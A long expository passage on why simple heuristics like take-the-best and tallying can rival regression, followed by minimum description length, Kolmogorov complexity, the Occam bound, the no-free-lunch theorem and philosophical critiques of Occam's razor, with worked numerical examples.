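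For the invented cities of Altburg and Neufeld, the football cue has a validity of 0.87, which gives it a weight of 0.74. The three cues that favour Neufeld have weights of 0.56, 0.54 and 0.42. The football cue gives the largest prediction, so the model chooses Altburg, as take-the-best does. If the model counted the predictions favouring each city, it would choose Neufeld, as tallying does.

This derivation is less convincing than the one for tallying. The prior only removes the overlap between cues, and a separate decision rule reduces the cues to one. Parpart and colleagues call the model misspecified because it treats one outcome as several. They have shown that a continuous series of models connects regression to take-the-best, but not that any coherent set of beliefs, however extreme, would lead a Bayesian to use take-the-best.

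### The test on the 20 data sets

Parpart and colleagues ran the half-ridge model on Czerlinski's 20 data sets, with the cues again reduced to yes or no. They trained it on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of 21 prior strengths. In all 20 data sets and at every training size, the most accurate model had a prior of intermediate strength, between the extremes of regression and tallying.

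Regression also beat tallying in this test, the reverse of the earlier result, because both methods now knew the cue directions. When Parpart and colleagues used their second model, which has to learn the directions, the earlier pattern returned. With 10 or 20 training comparisons, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 of the 20 data sets and take-the-best beat it in 18. Intermediate priors again did best overall.

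So tallying's earlier advantage came largely from regression getting the direction of cues wrong. In a small sample, regression can give a negative weight to a cue that should count in an object's favour. Once this error was ruled out, even weights estimated from ten comparisons were better than equal weights. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig likewise found that the directions of cues matter more than their order. The result also weakens an argument for tallying that goes back to Dawes, that people are good at judging which way a cue points, because if they are, they can build the same knowledge into a regression.

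The comparison has limits. Parpart and colleagues took the directions from each full data set, including the test comparisons, so both methods had better information than a real forecaster would have. The regression was also not quite ordinary, because fixing the signs of its weights already restrains the fit. The half-ridge test compared regression only with tallying, so it doesn't explain why take-the-best did so well in 18 data sets.

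An object could appear in both training and test comparisons, which might have helped the flexible models. When Parpart and colleagues sampled objects rather than comparisons, accuracy fell by a few percent, most of all for the models with weak priors. The best prior strengths stayed about the same.

### How much accuracy take-the-best gives up

The loss from using a heuristic instead of a better method may be too small to matter, but the philosopher Michael Bishop (2006) warns in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics* that the usual percentages understate it. On the 20 data sets, take-the-best predicted 71% of new pairs correctly, and a Bayesian network, which represents how the cues depend on one another, predicted 74%. But guessing would score 50%, and no method comes near 100% with these cues. Bishop estimates that take-the-best's loss is about 10% of the realistic range of scores. By the same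 reasoning, take-the-best's three-point lead over regression is also larger than it looks.

The loss can grow when people know little about the objects. In another commentary on Todd and Gigerenzer, Edgar Erdfelder and Martin Brandt randomly deleted some of the cue values for the 83 German cities. They compared take-the-best with naive Bayes and with a second Bayesian method, which stores which city is more often larger for every combination of cue values. When no values are missing, no method that relies on these cues can do better than this second one. When a value was missing, both Bayesian methods averaged over its possible values.

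| Cue values known | Remembering every combination | Naive Bayes | Take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.1% | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| 75% | 76.6% | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| 50% | 71.9% | 69.5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 63.7% | 63.1% | 59.4% |

Take-the-best matched naive Bayes only when every value was known. In a further simulation, people recognised only some of the cities. Take-the-best came close to the Bayesian methods again when recognised cities were larger 80% of the time, but fell further behind when recognition was no guide to size.

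The Bayesian methods drew their probabilities from all 83 cities, so the figures don't test predictions about new ones. Overfitting was therefore not a problem for these methods, and heuristics usually gain by avoiding it. The figures show how much ignoring cues hurts someone who understands the environment well but has gaps in their knowledge of particular cities.

### Unknown priors

Parpart and colleagues' general claim, that more information never hurts, holds for a Bayesian model that is correctly specified, meaning that its prior and assumed noise match how the environment produces its cases. The guarantee doesn't apply in the situations that interest Gigerenzer most, because unforeseen things can happen in them and nobody knows the right prior.

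This is a sound objection to the word "never", but it doesn't explain away the test results. Moderately strong priors did best on real data about house prices, mammals' sleep and many other subjects, although nobody had established that a Gaussian prior was right for any of them. The objection doesn't favour tallying either, because tallying with known directions amounts to a prior so strong that no evidence could show one cue to be better than another. Someone unsure of the right prior has no special reason to pick that one.

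Choosing the strength of the prior is a more serious difficulty. Parpart and colleagues tried all 21 strengths on the test comparisons and then looked for the one that performed best. A forecaster with only ten comparisons would have to fix the strength in advance or estimate it from those ten, and a poor choice could leave them worse off than tallying. The test shows that for each data set, some prior beat the heuristic, but not that a forecaster would have found it.

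Experience could help. In the tests of the second model, the best strength was roughly the same with 10, 20 or 115 comparisons, so a forecaster who had found a good value for one kind of problem could keep it as data accumulated. Another option is to make mistakes about the strength less costly. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) describes a penalty that pulls the weights towards those of a heuristic instead of towards zero:

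‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w − w_prior‖²

Here w_prior holds the weights that represent tallying or take-the-best. If θ is far too large, the forecaster gets the heuristic's answers.

People who use heuristics face a similar choice because they must decide which rule suits the problem. Richard Cooper, also commenting on Todd and Gigerenzer, complained that the programme didn't say when people would use which heuristic. Aidan Feeney added that the programme risked an infinite regress. Its members had objected that a person who works out the best moment to stop searching must first decide how much effort to spend on the calculation. Feeney pointed out that a person with several heuristics must likewise decide how to choose among them.

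Bishop argues that the conditions in which take-the-best does well are complicated and not obvious, so people may often apply it where it does badly, and it may be less accurate in daily life than in the contests. People who use heuristics therefore have to choose, as Bayesians do, unless a single heuristic works well nearly everywhere.

### Ideal reasoners and limited ones

A third reply is that results about ideal inference don't establish what people with limited time and knowledge should do. Todd and Gigerenzer compare the ideal Bayesian reasoner to a supernatural being with unlimited amounts of both. Real people have to look for information, often one piece at a time, and eventually stop. Calculating the best moment to stop doesn't solve the problem, because that calculation may take even more knowledge than the original problem.

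Parpart and colleagues largely accept this. They say they set aside limits on computation in their argument, and they leave open whether the brain can use intermediate priors or relies on heuristics because it can't.

The reply works as a defence of using heuristics. Bishop describes a person who knows that take-the-best is more reliable than her own judgement on some kind of problem. If she follows it, she will sometimes make a mistake that looking at all the evidence would have prevented. She will still make fewer mistakes overall, because when the rule's answer differs from hers, the rule is right more often. It would be reasonable for her to ignore evidence that an ideal reasoner would use.

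However, accepting this defence means giving up part of what the programme had claimed. Gigerenzer and Brighton wrote in 2009 that "minds would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies", even if these took no extra effort. If heuristics are justified because searching and thinking take effort, then people who use them give up some accuracy to save effort, which is the older view that the programme set out to replace. Parpart and colleagues' results contradict the 2009 claim for the 20 data sets, because they show that there was something to gain from a well-chosen prior if computation took no effort.

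"Less is more" can mean two things here. The first is that a particular method using less information can beat a particular method using more. The contests established this, and Parpart and colleagues reproduced it. The second is that no method could make good use of the extra information, and the evidence is against that.

The programme's most striking example of "less is more" doesn't support the second claim either. Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagined three brothers taking a quiz on which of two German cities is larger, with pairs drawn from the 50 largest. The eldest recognises all 50 and gets 60% right. The middle brother recognises 25. When he recognises only one city of a pair, he picks it and is right 80% of the time. If he also gets 60% right when he recognises both and guesses when he recognises neither, he scores about 68% overall, which is higher than his better-informed brother's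 score.

In another commentary on Todd and Gigerenzer, the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that knowledge explains this result. The middle brother knows which of the two cities he recognises, and that recognised cities tend to be larger. The eldest recognises every city, so he can't use recognition to choose between them. On this view, the middle brother has a cue that the eldest lacks and isn't ignoring useful information.

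Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tries to show that ignoring cues can be optimal even for a Bayesian. He considers someone who doesn't know how reliable their evidence is. If they give enough probability to extreme levels of reliability, the best policy is to stop after a limited number of cues. Under a further condition, this policy leads to the same choices as take-the-best.

This is consistent with Parpart and colleagues, because the two papers define "best" differently. Bogdan's measure, expected free energy, penalises becoming committed to a conclusion, which makes it worthwhile to stop early. Someone who cared only about accuracy could average over their uncertainty about the evidence and still use every cue.

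Bogdan also tested the idea on seven language models by varying how many reasoning steps they wrote before answering. On questions without a settled answer, such as moral dilemmas and forecasts of one-off events, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17 percentage points. It caused no such drop on questions with definite answers. The effect was clearest in the capable mid-sized and large models, weaker in the two most advanced, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. The models were made to reason longer about the same question but were given no new facts, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a forecaster should ignore available cues.

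## The case that shorter descriptions generalise better

Ridge regression uses a prior that favours small weights, but a prior can also favour models that take few bits to write down. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff suggested that the best model of some data is the shortest program that prints them, and in 1978 Jorma Rissanen built a practical method for choosing statistical models on a similar idea. The argument for preferring short descriptions starts from the fact that only a few models can have them, so it would take a lot of luck for one of those few to fit many cases by accident.

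### Why few descriptions can be short

In this theory, a description is a string of 0s and 1s from which a reader can recover the original exactly. Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second records fair coin tosses, so the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole string. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order, and a code designed for such strings shortens it to about 7,200 bits.

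Most strings, like the second one, cannot be shortened much, whatever the code. Only two descriptions are one bit long, four are two bits long and eight are three bits long, so there are far fewer short descriptions than strings to describe. Fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

The theory uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Suppose the codewords for a, b and c are 0, 10 and 11. A reader can then split 01011 into 0, 10 and 11 without commas. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

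The lengths of the codewords in a prefix code, L₁, L₂ and so on, obey the Kraft inequality:

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … ≤ 1

To see why, toss a fair coin, write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and stop when the results spell out a codeword. A codeword of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). Two codewords can't both come up, because neither begins with the other, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. In the example, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which already add up to 1, so a fourth codeword can't be added.

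Conversely, any set of probabilities has a prefix code that gives an item of probability P a codeword of log₂(1/P) bits, rounded up. Choosing a code for models therefore amounts to choosing a prior over them. A model with a ten-bit description has a prior probability of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves it.

### The shortest program

The most general code is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen universal computer, one that can run any program. Andrey Kolmogorov, Gregory Chaitin and Solomonoff independently proved that switching languages changes this length by at most a constant that is the same for every object. The constant can be large compared with a small data set.

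Solomonoff's prior gives a model h the weight 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for h in a prefix code. By the Kraft inequality, the weights add up to at most 1 even though there are infinitely many models. The prior gives every computable model some weight, but a model whose shortest program is 100 bits longer than another's starts with a weight about 10³⁰ times smaller.

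Nobody can use this prior exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every string. But any program that outputs a string gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* uses the size of a stored model file as an upper bound on a neural network's complexity.

### Minimum description length on a small data set

Rissanen's minimum description length principle, or MDL, avoids the problem by using less general codes, whose lengths people can calculate. Its earliest form is the two-part code. For each model H, one adds the bits needed to describe the model to the bits needed to describe the data D with the model's help, and chooses the model with the smallest total:

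L(H) + L(D | H), where L(D | H) = log₂(1/P(D | H))

An outcome that the model considers likely costs little, so a good fit makes the second part short.

In an invented weather record, each of 65 days is either wet or dry. We leave out the first two days, which add the same length to the description under every model. Of the other 63 days, 21 were wet. Rain followed a dry day 7 times out of 42 and a wet day 14 times out of 21. Looking two days back adds little. It rained on 5 of the 35 days that followed two dry days, and on 2 of the 7 that followed a wet day and then a dry one. It rained on 10 of the 14 days that followed two wet days, and on 4 of the 7 that followed a dry day and then a wet one.

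The table compares four models, with 6 bits for each probability, which is enough to pick one of 64 values.

| Chance of rain | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one half | 0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| Fixed, but estimated | 6 | 57.9 | 63.9 |
| Depends on yesterday | 12 | 46.6 | 58.6 |
| Depends on the last two days | 24 | 45.7 | 69.7 |

The third model has the smallest total. It gives a dry day after a dry day a probability of 5/6, so encoding one takes 0.26 bits, whereas encoding rain after a dry day takes 2.6. The fourth model fits slightly better, but its two extra probabilities take 12 bits to state and shorten the encoded data by less than one bit.

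The preference for the third model depends on the amount of data. If the record were a hundred times as long with the same frequencies, the fourth model would describe the data in about 85 fewer bits than the third. Its extra probabilities would take about 25 bits to write down, even if we wrote them more precisely to suit the longer record, so its total description would be shorter.

The result can also depend on the code. Grünwald explains that 6 bits per probability is needlessly precise for a sample of this size, and that about half as many are enough. With 3 bits each, the third model still gives the shortest description, at about 53 bits, but the fixed estimated chance now gives a shorter one than the chance of one half. Grünwald considers this dependence on the code the weak point of the two-part method. Almost any code for the models will lead to good choices given enough data, but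 the method doesn't specify which code to use when data are scarce.

Later versions of MDL reduce this freedom by penalising a whole family of models for its flexibility. Grünwald gives the example of two formulas from psychology for how bright a light of intensity x looks: Stevens's, y = axᵇ, and Fechner's, y = a ln(x + b). Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated samples of four noisy observations from Fechner's formula, yet Stevens's fitted better in 67% of the samples. Both formulas have two parameters, so a penalty based only on the number of parameters would be the same for each, but the later versions of MDL penalise Stevens's more.

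### Compression as prediction

The link between compression and new cases is clearest in another code, the prequential code, which never describes the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a message from Alice to Bob. Both start with the same learning method. Alice sends the first outcome, both update their models on it, and she uses the updated model to send the next. They repeat this until every outcome is sent. Each outcome takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave that outcome before being updated on it.

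*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives a formula that Alice and Bob can use for the weather record. After m days, of which m₁ were wet, the chance of rain on the next day is (m₁ + ½)/(m + 1). If the chance depends on the previous day's weather, they keep separate counts for days after rain and days after dry weather. Using this formula, the record takes about 61 bits if the estimated chance is fixed, 52 if it depends on the previous day, and 54 if it depends on the previous two days.

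The last model loses because it has to estimate four probabilities, each from fewer days, so its early forecasts are worse. Alice and Bob made every forecast before they knew the outcome, so the total length measures how well a model predicts unseen cases. In this code, compressing the data well is the same as predicting them well, one case at a time. Yang and colleagues apply the idea to large neural networks, measuring complexity by the number of bits used for learning.

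Grünwald defends MDL as a strategy for small samples against critics who ask why simple models should suit a complex world. He says it doesn't assume that simple models are more likely to be true. He imagines noisy data from an exponential curve, which no polynomial matches exactly. MDL would select a low-degree polynomial at first and higher degrees as data accumulated, and its predictions would approach the true curve. As in the temperature simulation, a model too simple to be right can predict better than a more complex one while data are scarce.

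Minimum description length (MDL) can fail when every available model is wrong. Grünwald and John Langford constructed classification problems in which MDL keeps choosing an overly complex rule no matter how much data it has. Grünwald finds this "a bit ironic", because Rissanen designed the method so that it wouldn't need a true model.

### The Occam bound

MDL is a method for choosing a model, but it doesn't by itself give a bound on the chosen model's error on new cases. In *Occam's razor* (1987), Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved that if an algorithm quickly finds a nearly shortest rule consistent with all the observations, it learns to predict new cases.

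Suppose a rule's true error, meaning its error rate over all cases, is more than ε. The probability that it gets n independent cases right is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If there are N candidate rules, the probability that any rule this bad fits all n cases is at most N·e^(−εn). With 512 candidates and 500 cases, this is below 5% when ε is 0.02. So if one of the 512 rules fits all 500 cases, a researcher can be 95% confident that its true error is below 2%.

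Most rules make some mistakes on the training data, so a more general version is needed. It also lets some rules have longer descriptions than others. The proof has three steps:

1. **One rule.** Take a rule chosen before anyone sees the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).
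2. **Sharing the risk.** Let δ be the total probability of failure that we accept, such as 0.05. Give a rule with a description of L bits the share δ·2^(−L). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives that rule's margin.
3. **Adding up.** The probability that at least one rule exceeds its margin is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities. This is the union bound. The shares add up to δ times the sum of all the 2^(−L), which by the Kraft inequality is at most δ.

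So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The guarantee covers all the rules at once, so it covers whichever one the researcher picks after seeing the data. It needs the L term to do this. A rule chosen beforehand needs no L term, and 500 cases fix its true error to within 0.055 of its observed error, however long its description. This is why a hold-out test works equally well for simple and complex models. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends such a test for reporting a model's accuracy. The Occam bound is useful when a researcher wants to fit and judge a model on the same cases.

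### The bound applied to the heuristics

The table applies the bound to the methods in the German cities contest, which has nine yes-or-no cues that can each point either way. A single-cue rule uses one cue and one direction, so there are 18 possible rules. Tallying needs a direction for each of the nine cues, which gives 2⁹, or 512, possible rules. Take-the-best also needs an order for the cues, and with 9!, or 362,880, possible orders, it has about 186 million versions. The last row is for a linear model with nine weights of 8 bits each. The gap is the most by which true error can exceed training error under the bound, with δ set to 0.05.

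| Method | Bits | Gap with 500 cases | Gap with 41 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cue rule | 4.2 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Tallying | 9 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Take-the-best | 27.5 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Nine 8-bit weights | 72 | 0.23 | 0.80 |

These gaps assume that the method is chosen in advance. Covering all four methods at once requires 2 more bits in the code to name the method, which adds less than 0.01 to each gap in the 500-case column.

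With 500 cases, the heuristics have clearly better guarantees than the linear model. But the linear model takes 72 bits only because it uses 8 bits per weight. With 3 bits per weight it would need 27, slightly fewer than take-the-best. Someone using take-the-best looks up few cues, but its description isn't especially short, because it has to include the order and direction of all nine.

The bound requires the cases to be independent, which Langford calls the theory's only unverifiable assumption. Pairs drawn from the same cities are not independent. The 83 cities form 3,403 pairs, but each city appears in 82 of them, so one unusual city can distort the results for many pairs. Even if we treat the cities as a random sample, they provide only 41 pairs with no city in common, which is why the table includes its last column. A gap of 0.52 gives no useful guarantee for take-the-best, because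 guessing already achieves an error of 0.5.

The bound is of limited use in explaining the contests. Heuristics had their largest advantage in samples of a few dozen objects or fewer, where the bound guarantees little for any but the very shortest methods. It is consistent with the variance explanation, but it doesn't predict the size of take-the-best's lead over regression.

The researcher must also fix the code before seeing the data. Otherwise, the best-fitting rule could be given the codeword "0" afterwards and would appear to be only one bit long. Ignoring how the cues were selected is a less obvious form of the same mistake. If someone tries 100 cues and keeps the nine that work best, describing that choice takes about 41 bits, so tallying those nine takes 50 bits instead of 9. For Google Flu Trends, just naming the 45 queries chosen from 50 million would take about 965 bits.

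The bound holds even if the code gives short descriptions to rules that turn out to fit badly, but it becomes less useful. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes this point about decision trees, where prior knowledge about which trees are likely to do well tightens the bound if it is correct and can loosen it if it is not.

Restricting a tree's form can also make its description much shorter. A tree that asks nine yes-or-no questions before every answer has 512 end points and needs 512 bits, one for the answer at each end point. A fast-and-frugal tree with the same nine questions needs at most about 35 bits to specify the order of the questions and the exit at each one. With 500 cases, the gap is about 0.17 for the fast-and-frugal tree and 0.60 for the full tree.

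A forecaster needs a low training error as well as a small gap, because the bound only limits how far true error can exceed training error. Suppose that on 500 independent pairs the football cue alone and take-the-best had the same error rates as on the 83 cities, giving training errors of 0.39 and 0.26. The bound would then put the true error of the football rule below 0.47 and that of take-the-best below 0.41. Take-the-best has the better guarantee, despite being the longer rule, because its training error is so much lower.

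A model with a better guarantee can still have a higher true error. The bound is an upper limit that has to hold for every possible source of independent cases, so on a particular problem a model with a long description may have a true error far below its bound.

### How a flexible model spreads its probability

Bayesian statistics favours simple models even when the prior doesn't. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, explains this with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is that each number is the previous one plus a fixed whole number. Another is that each number x is followed by cx³ + dx² + e, where c, d and e are fractions. Both can fit the sequence perfectly. The first predicts that 15 and 19 come next, and the second predicts −19.9 and 1043.8.

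MacKay gives the two theories equal prior probability and compares how probable each makes the data. In the first theory, the starting number and the step can each be any whole number from −50 to 50. Only one of the 101 × 101 combinations gives the observed sequence, so the sequence has a probability of about 0.0001. In the second theory, each fraction has a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50. Very few combinations give the sequence, so its probability is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The odds are about forty million to one in favour of the first theory.

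The cubic theory loses because it could have produced so many other sequences. A theory's probabilities for all possible data sets must add up to 1, so one that allows for more data sets has to give most of them less. For a model with one adjustable parameter, MacKay approximates the result as

probability of the data ≈ best fit × (range of values left after the data / range allowed before)

He calls the second factor the Occam factor. If a parameter could have been anywhere between 0 and 100 and the data narrow it to a range of 5, the factor is 1/20. Parameters that need fine tuning therefore carry a larger penalty than those that only need to be roughly right.

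This penalty is for the range of a theory's predictions, not the length of its formula. Suppose someone had announced the exact values of c, d and e beforehand, leaving only the starting number open. That theory would have given the sequence a probability of 1/101, and the odds would favour it over the "add a number" theory by 101 to one. Such a theory is implausible because nobody had a reason to pick those fractions in advance. A Bayesian has to express this in the theory's prior probability, and in a two-part code it appears as the bits needed to write the fractions down.

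MDL and Bayesian inference are therefore closely related. If a model's prior probability is 2^(−L(H)), the model with the smallest two-part total is also the most probable one given the data. MacKay's odds of forty million to one correspond to a saving of about 25 bits. In the weather example, the prequential lengths are exactly what a Bayesian would calculate with Jeffreys' prior, a standard prior, on each chance of rain. The model that uses only yesterday's weather beats the next best by about 2.3 bits, which means odds of about five to one in its favour.

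An ideal Bayesian predicts by averaging over all the models, weighted by their probabilities, whereas MDL, when used to select a model, keeps only one. MDL also allows codes that don't correspond to any Bayesian prior, including some designed to keep the worst possible excess length small.

Strict Bayesians and proponents of MDL also disagree about what a prior means. For a strict Bayesian, it expresses belief, which is awkward when the statistician knows that every model being considered is false. Grünwald notes that one such false model, naive Bayes, still filters spam well. In MDL, the prior is only a device for getting short codes, so using it doesn't require believing that one of the models is true.

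## The case that shortness is no guide by itself

A researcher who uses the Occam bound has to choose a code before seeing the data, and the theory does not specify which one. Sceptics argue that short rules predict well only if the chosen code happens to give short descriptions to accurate rules, and that no theorem can guarantee this.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a box has a lamp and two switches, marked L and R. L is on the west side, but turning the box round moves it to the east. Each case has three yes-or-no inputs: whether L is up, whether R is up, and whether someone has turned the box. An observer has seen six of the eight possible cases.

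| Switch L | Switch R | Box turned | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | no | off |
| down | up | no | off |
| up | down | no | on |
| up | up | no | on |
| down | down | yes | off |
| up | up | yes | on |
| up | down | yes | not seen |
| down | up | yes | not seen |

The rules "the lamp follows switch L" and "the lamp follows the west switch" both fit all six observations. They differ only in their predictions for the unseen cases.

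The lamp could behave in four ways in those two cases. The next table gives the number of correct predictions for each rule, and for a third rule that was wrong in half of the observed cases.

| Lamp in the two unseen cases | Follows L | Follows the west switch | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, off | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| off, on | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| on, on | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| off, off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

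If the four outcomes are equally likely, every rule gets one of the two cases right on average. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that this holds in general. When there are two labels, every learning method gets half of the unseen cases right, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the cases (recounted in Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*).

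The result depends on giving all 256 possible labellings of the box the same probability, which amounts to labelling each case by a separate toss of a fair coin. The six observed labels then carry no information about the other two, so a preference for short rules predicts those two no better and no worse than a preference for long rules.

Sterkenburg discusses a version of the theorem that involves no averaging. Every learning method does badly on some problem where another method does well. This version needs no assumption about how probable each problem is, so a forecaster can't use it to work out how often to expect such problems.

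Neither version contradicts the Occam bound. If coin tosses decide the labels, short rules rarely fit. The box has eight very short rules: the lamp can follow one of the three inputs, do the opposite of one, or stay always on or always off. The chance that any of the eight fits six coin tosses is 1 in 8, and with 20 tosses it is below 1 in 100,000. Someone who finds a short rule that fits many cases therefore has good reason to doubt that coin tosses produced the labels.

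### Short in which language?

An observer who records the positions of L and R can state the rule about L in a few words. To state the rule about the west switch, they must say that the lamp follows L if the box is in its original position and R if someone has turned it. For an observer who records the west and east switches, the rule about the west switch is short and the rule about L is long. Neither vocabulary is contrived. If each observer trusts the rule that is shorter in their own vocabulary, they will make opposite predictions about both unseen cases.

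Most people would bet on L because they know that the wiring turns with the box, which has nothing to do with the length of a sentence. The philosopher John Norton, whose view Sterkenburg discusses, holds that all appeals to simplicity in inductive reasoning similarly stand in for particular background facts. On this view, a short description is a guide to the truth only if someone has chosen a language in which the truth is short.

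The usual defence is the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity. For any two universal programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x in the two languages. To prove it, write an interpreter for B in language A and put it in front of the shortest B program for x. The result is an A program for x, and it is longer than the B program only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. The interpreter doesn't depend on x, so its length hardly matters when x is very long.

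When x is short, the interpreter can matter more than anything else. For the box, it would be a dictionary entry listing which switch is on the west side in each position, and that entry is longer than either rule. If c is 1,000 bits, a rule that is 50 bits shorter than its rival in one language could be up to 1,950 bits longer in another, because changing languages can lengthen its description by up to 1,000 bits and shorten its rival's by as much. In the Occam bound, a description of 1,000 bits allows a gap of 0.83 between training error and true error with 500 cases, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. With a million cases, the gap is below 0.02. The choice of language therefore matters most when data are scarce, which is also when forecasters most need a reason to prefer one rule to another.

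In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth pointed out a further limit of the theorem. The theorem concerns shortest programs, which no computer can find in general, so anyone making actual predictions has to use a computable approximation.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that we should expect dependence on language, because how easily a learner can find a rule also depends on how it writes the rule down. For some logical rules, finding a version that fits the data is computationally intractable if the learner must write it as a short list of alternatives, any of which is enough, but can be done efficiently if the learner may write a list of conditions that must all hold. This is a good reason to choose a language carefully, but it supports the sceptics' claim that much of the knowledge lies in that choice.

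### Domingos's two razors

In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos separated two claims that are both called Occam's razor. The first is that if two models predict new cases equally well, we should prefer the simpler one because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is that if two models have the same training error, the simpler one will probably predict new cases better.

Domingos rejected only the claim that simpler models predict more accurately. A doctor who prefers a fast-and-frugal tree because it is easy to remember and explain still has a sound reason, since that reason does not depend on any theorem about prediction.

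His argument against the claim about accuracy starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that for every field where the simpler model is more accurate, there is another possible field where it is less accurate. He also denied that bounds like the Occam bound support the claim. As Sterkenburg quotes him, they apply when a researcher picks a small set of models in advance and "by good fortune" one of them fits the data. They don't help the researcher choose that set.

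These arguments refute the claim as a universal law. They don't settle whether simpler models are usually more accurate on the problems people actually face, which is a question for experiments.

### Larger models that predict better

Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, tested whether simpler decision trees generalise better. He wrote C4.5X, an extension that added branches to trees grown by C4.5, the program that Chater and colleagues used on the German cities. The new branches affected only regions with no training cases, so the larger tree classified every training case as the smaller one did.

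One of Webb's illustrations has ten training cases, three positive and seven negative, each described by two numbers, A and B. All three cases with a low A are positive, so C4.5 labels the whole low-A region positive. But the part of that region where B is high contains no cases, and all five cases with a high B are negative. Webb scored the evidence for a class as (P + 1)/(T + 2), where P of T cases belong to that class. The five high-B cases give negative a score of 0.86, and the three low-A cases give positive 0.80, so C4.5X adds a branch that labels the empty part negative.

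Webb ran both programs on 13 real data sets, most of them medical, and randomly split each into training and test cases 100 times. C4.5 produces a full tree and a pruned one with weakly supported branches removed, and Webb extended both. In most cases the trees grew by about half. Of the 26 comparisons, 15 showed a statistically significant gain in accuracy and two a significant loss. Both losses were on the same thyroid data, where accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.46%.

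The gains were small, at most 1.6 percentage points. Webb chose where to add branches by assuming that similar cases belong to the same class, so the experiment doesn't show that size itself improves prediction. His figures for one data set, on diabetes among the Pima people, suggest that size made little difference.

| Tree | Average number of nodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 165 | 70.2% |
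| Full, with added branches | 239 | 71.3% |
| Pruned | 112 | 72.2% |
| Pruned, with added branches | 164 | 72.8% |

Pruning the tree made it smaller and more accurate. Adding branches then made it more accurate still, and brought it back to almost its original size.

In earlier experiments, Patrick Murphy and Michael Pazzani found that on some artificial problems the smallest decision trees that fitted the data predicted less well than slightly larger ones. Murphy later found that preferring small trees worked well when the rule that generated the data was simple, and preferring large trees worked well when it was complex.

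Ensembles are a more familiar counterexample. An ensemble combines several models by a vote or an average, so it takes longer to describe than any one of them, yet it often predicts better than a single model. Machine Learning Mastery, a teaching website, says that researchers long treated this as an inconvenient finding and mostly ignored it.

Ensembles work because averaging reduces variance. In the earlier temperature example, a flexible method had no bias and a variance of 24, while a stiff one had a total error of 9.7, excluding noise. Averaging three independent fits of the flexible method would reduce its variance to 8, making it the better method even though its description would be three times as long. A forecaster with a single sample can't get independent fits. A common substitute is to fit each model to a random redraw of the same cases, but the models then share some of their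 errors, so the gain is smaller.

Brighton and Gigerenzer, who favour simple rules, also think that bias and variance explain more about prediction than Occam's razor does. A short description is one way to keep variance low, and averaging is another.

An advocate of minimum description length could reply that these results count only against measuring the length of the finished model. The prequential code doesn't include a description of the model, so extra branches in C4.5X or extra members in an ensemble would not by themselves make the code longer. Its length would depend on how well each method predicted each case before seeing it. This reply keeps the link between compression and prediction, but gives up the idea that one can compare two fitted models and trust the shorter.

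Domingos drew a similar conclusion. In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, he proposed estimating a rule's error from the search that led to it, and reported that this made a rule-learning program significantly more accurate. By this method, the same rule has a higher expected error if the program tried thousands of others before finding it than if it was among the first tried.

### Can philosophers justify the razor?

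Judea Pearl studied bounds of this kind in 1978, nine years before Blumer and colleagues published theirs, and concluded that no "logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". He noticed that the proofs use only the number of candidate rules, so in the earlier calculation with 512 candidates and 500 cases, the guarantee would be the same if all 512 rules were extremely long.

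The philosopher Daniel Herrmann developed this into an objection in 2020. Blumer and colleagues' algorithm looks for a nearly shortest rule. Herrmann described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that searches the same number of rules, but only the most complex ones, and argued that it learns from equally few cases. If both algorithms work, the success of the first is not evidence that simplicity helps.

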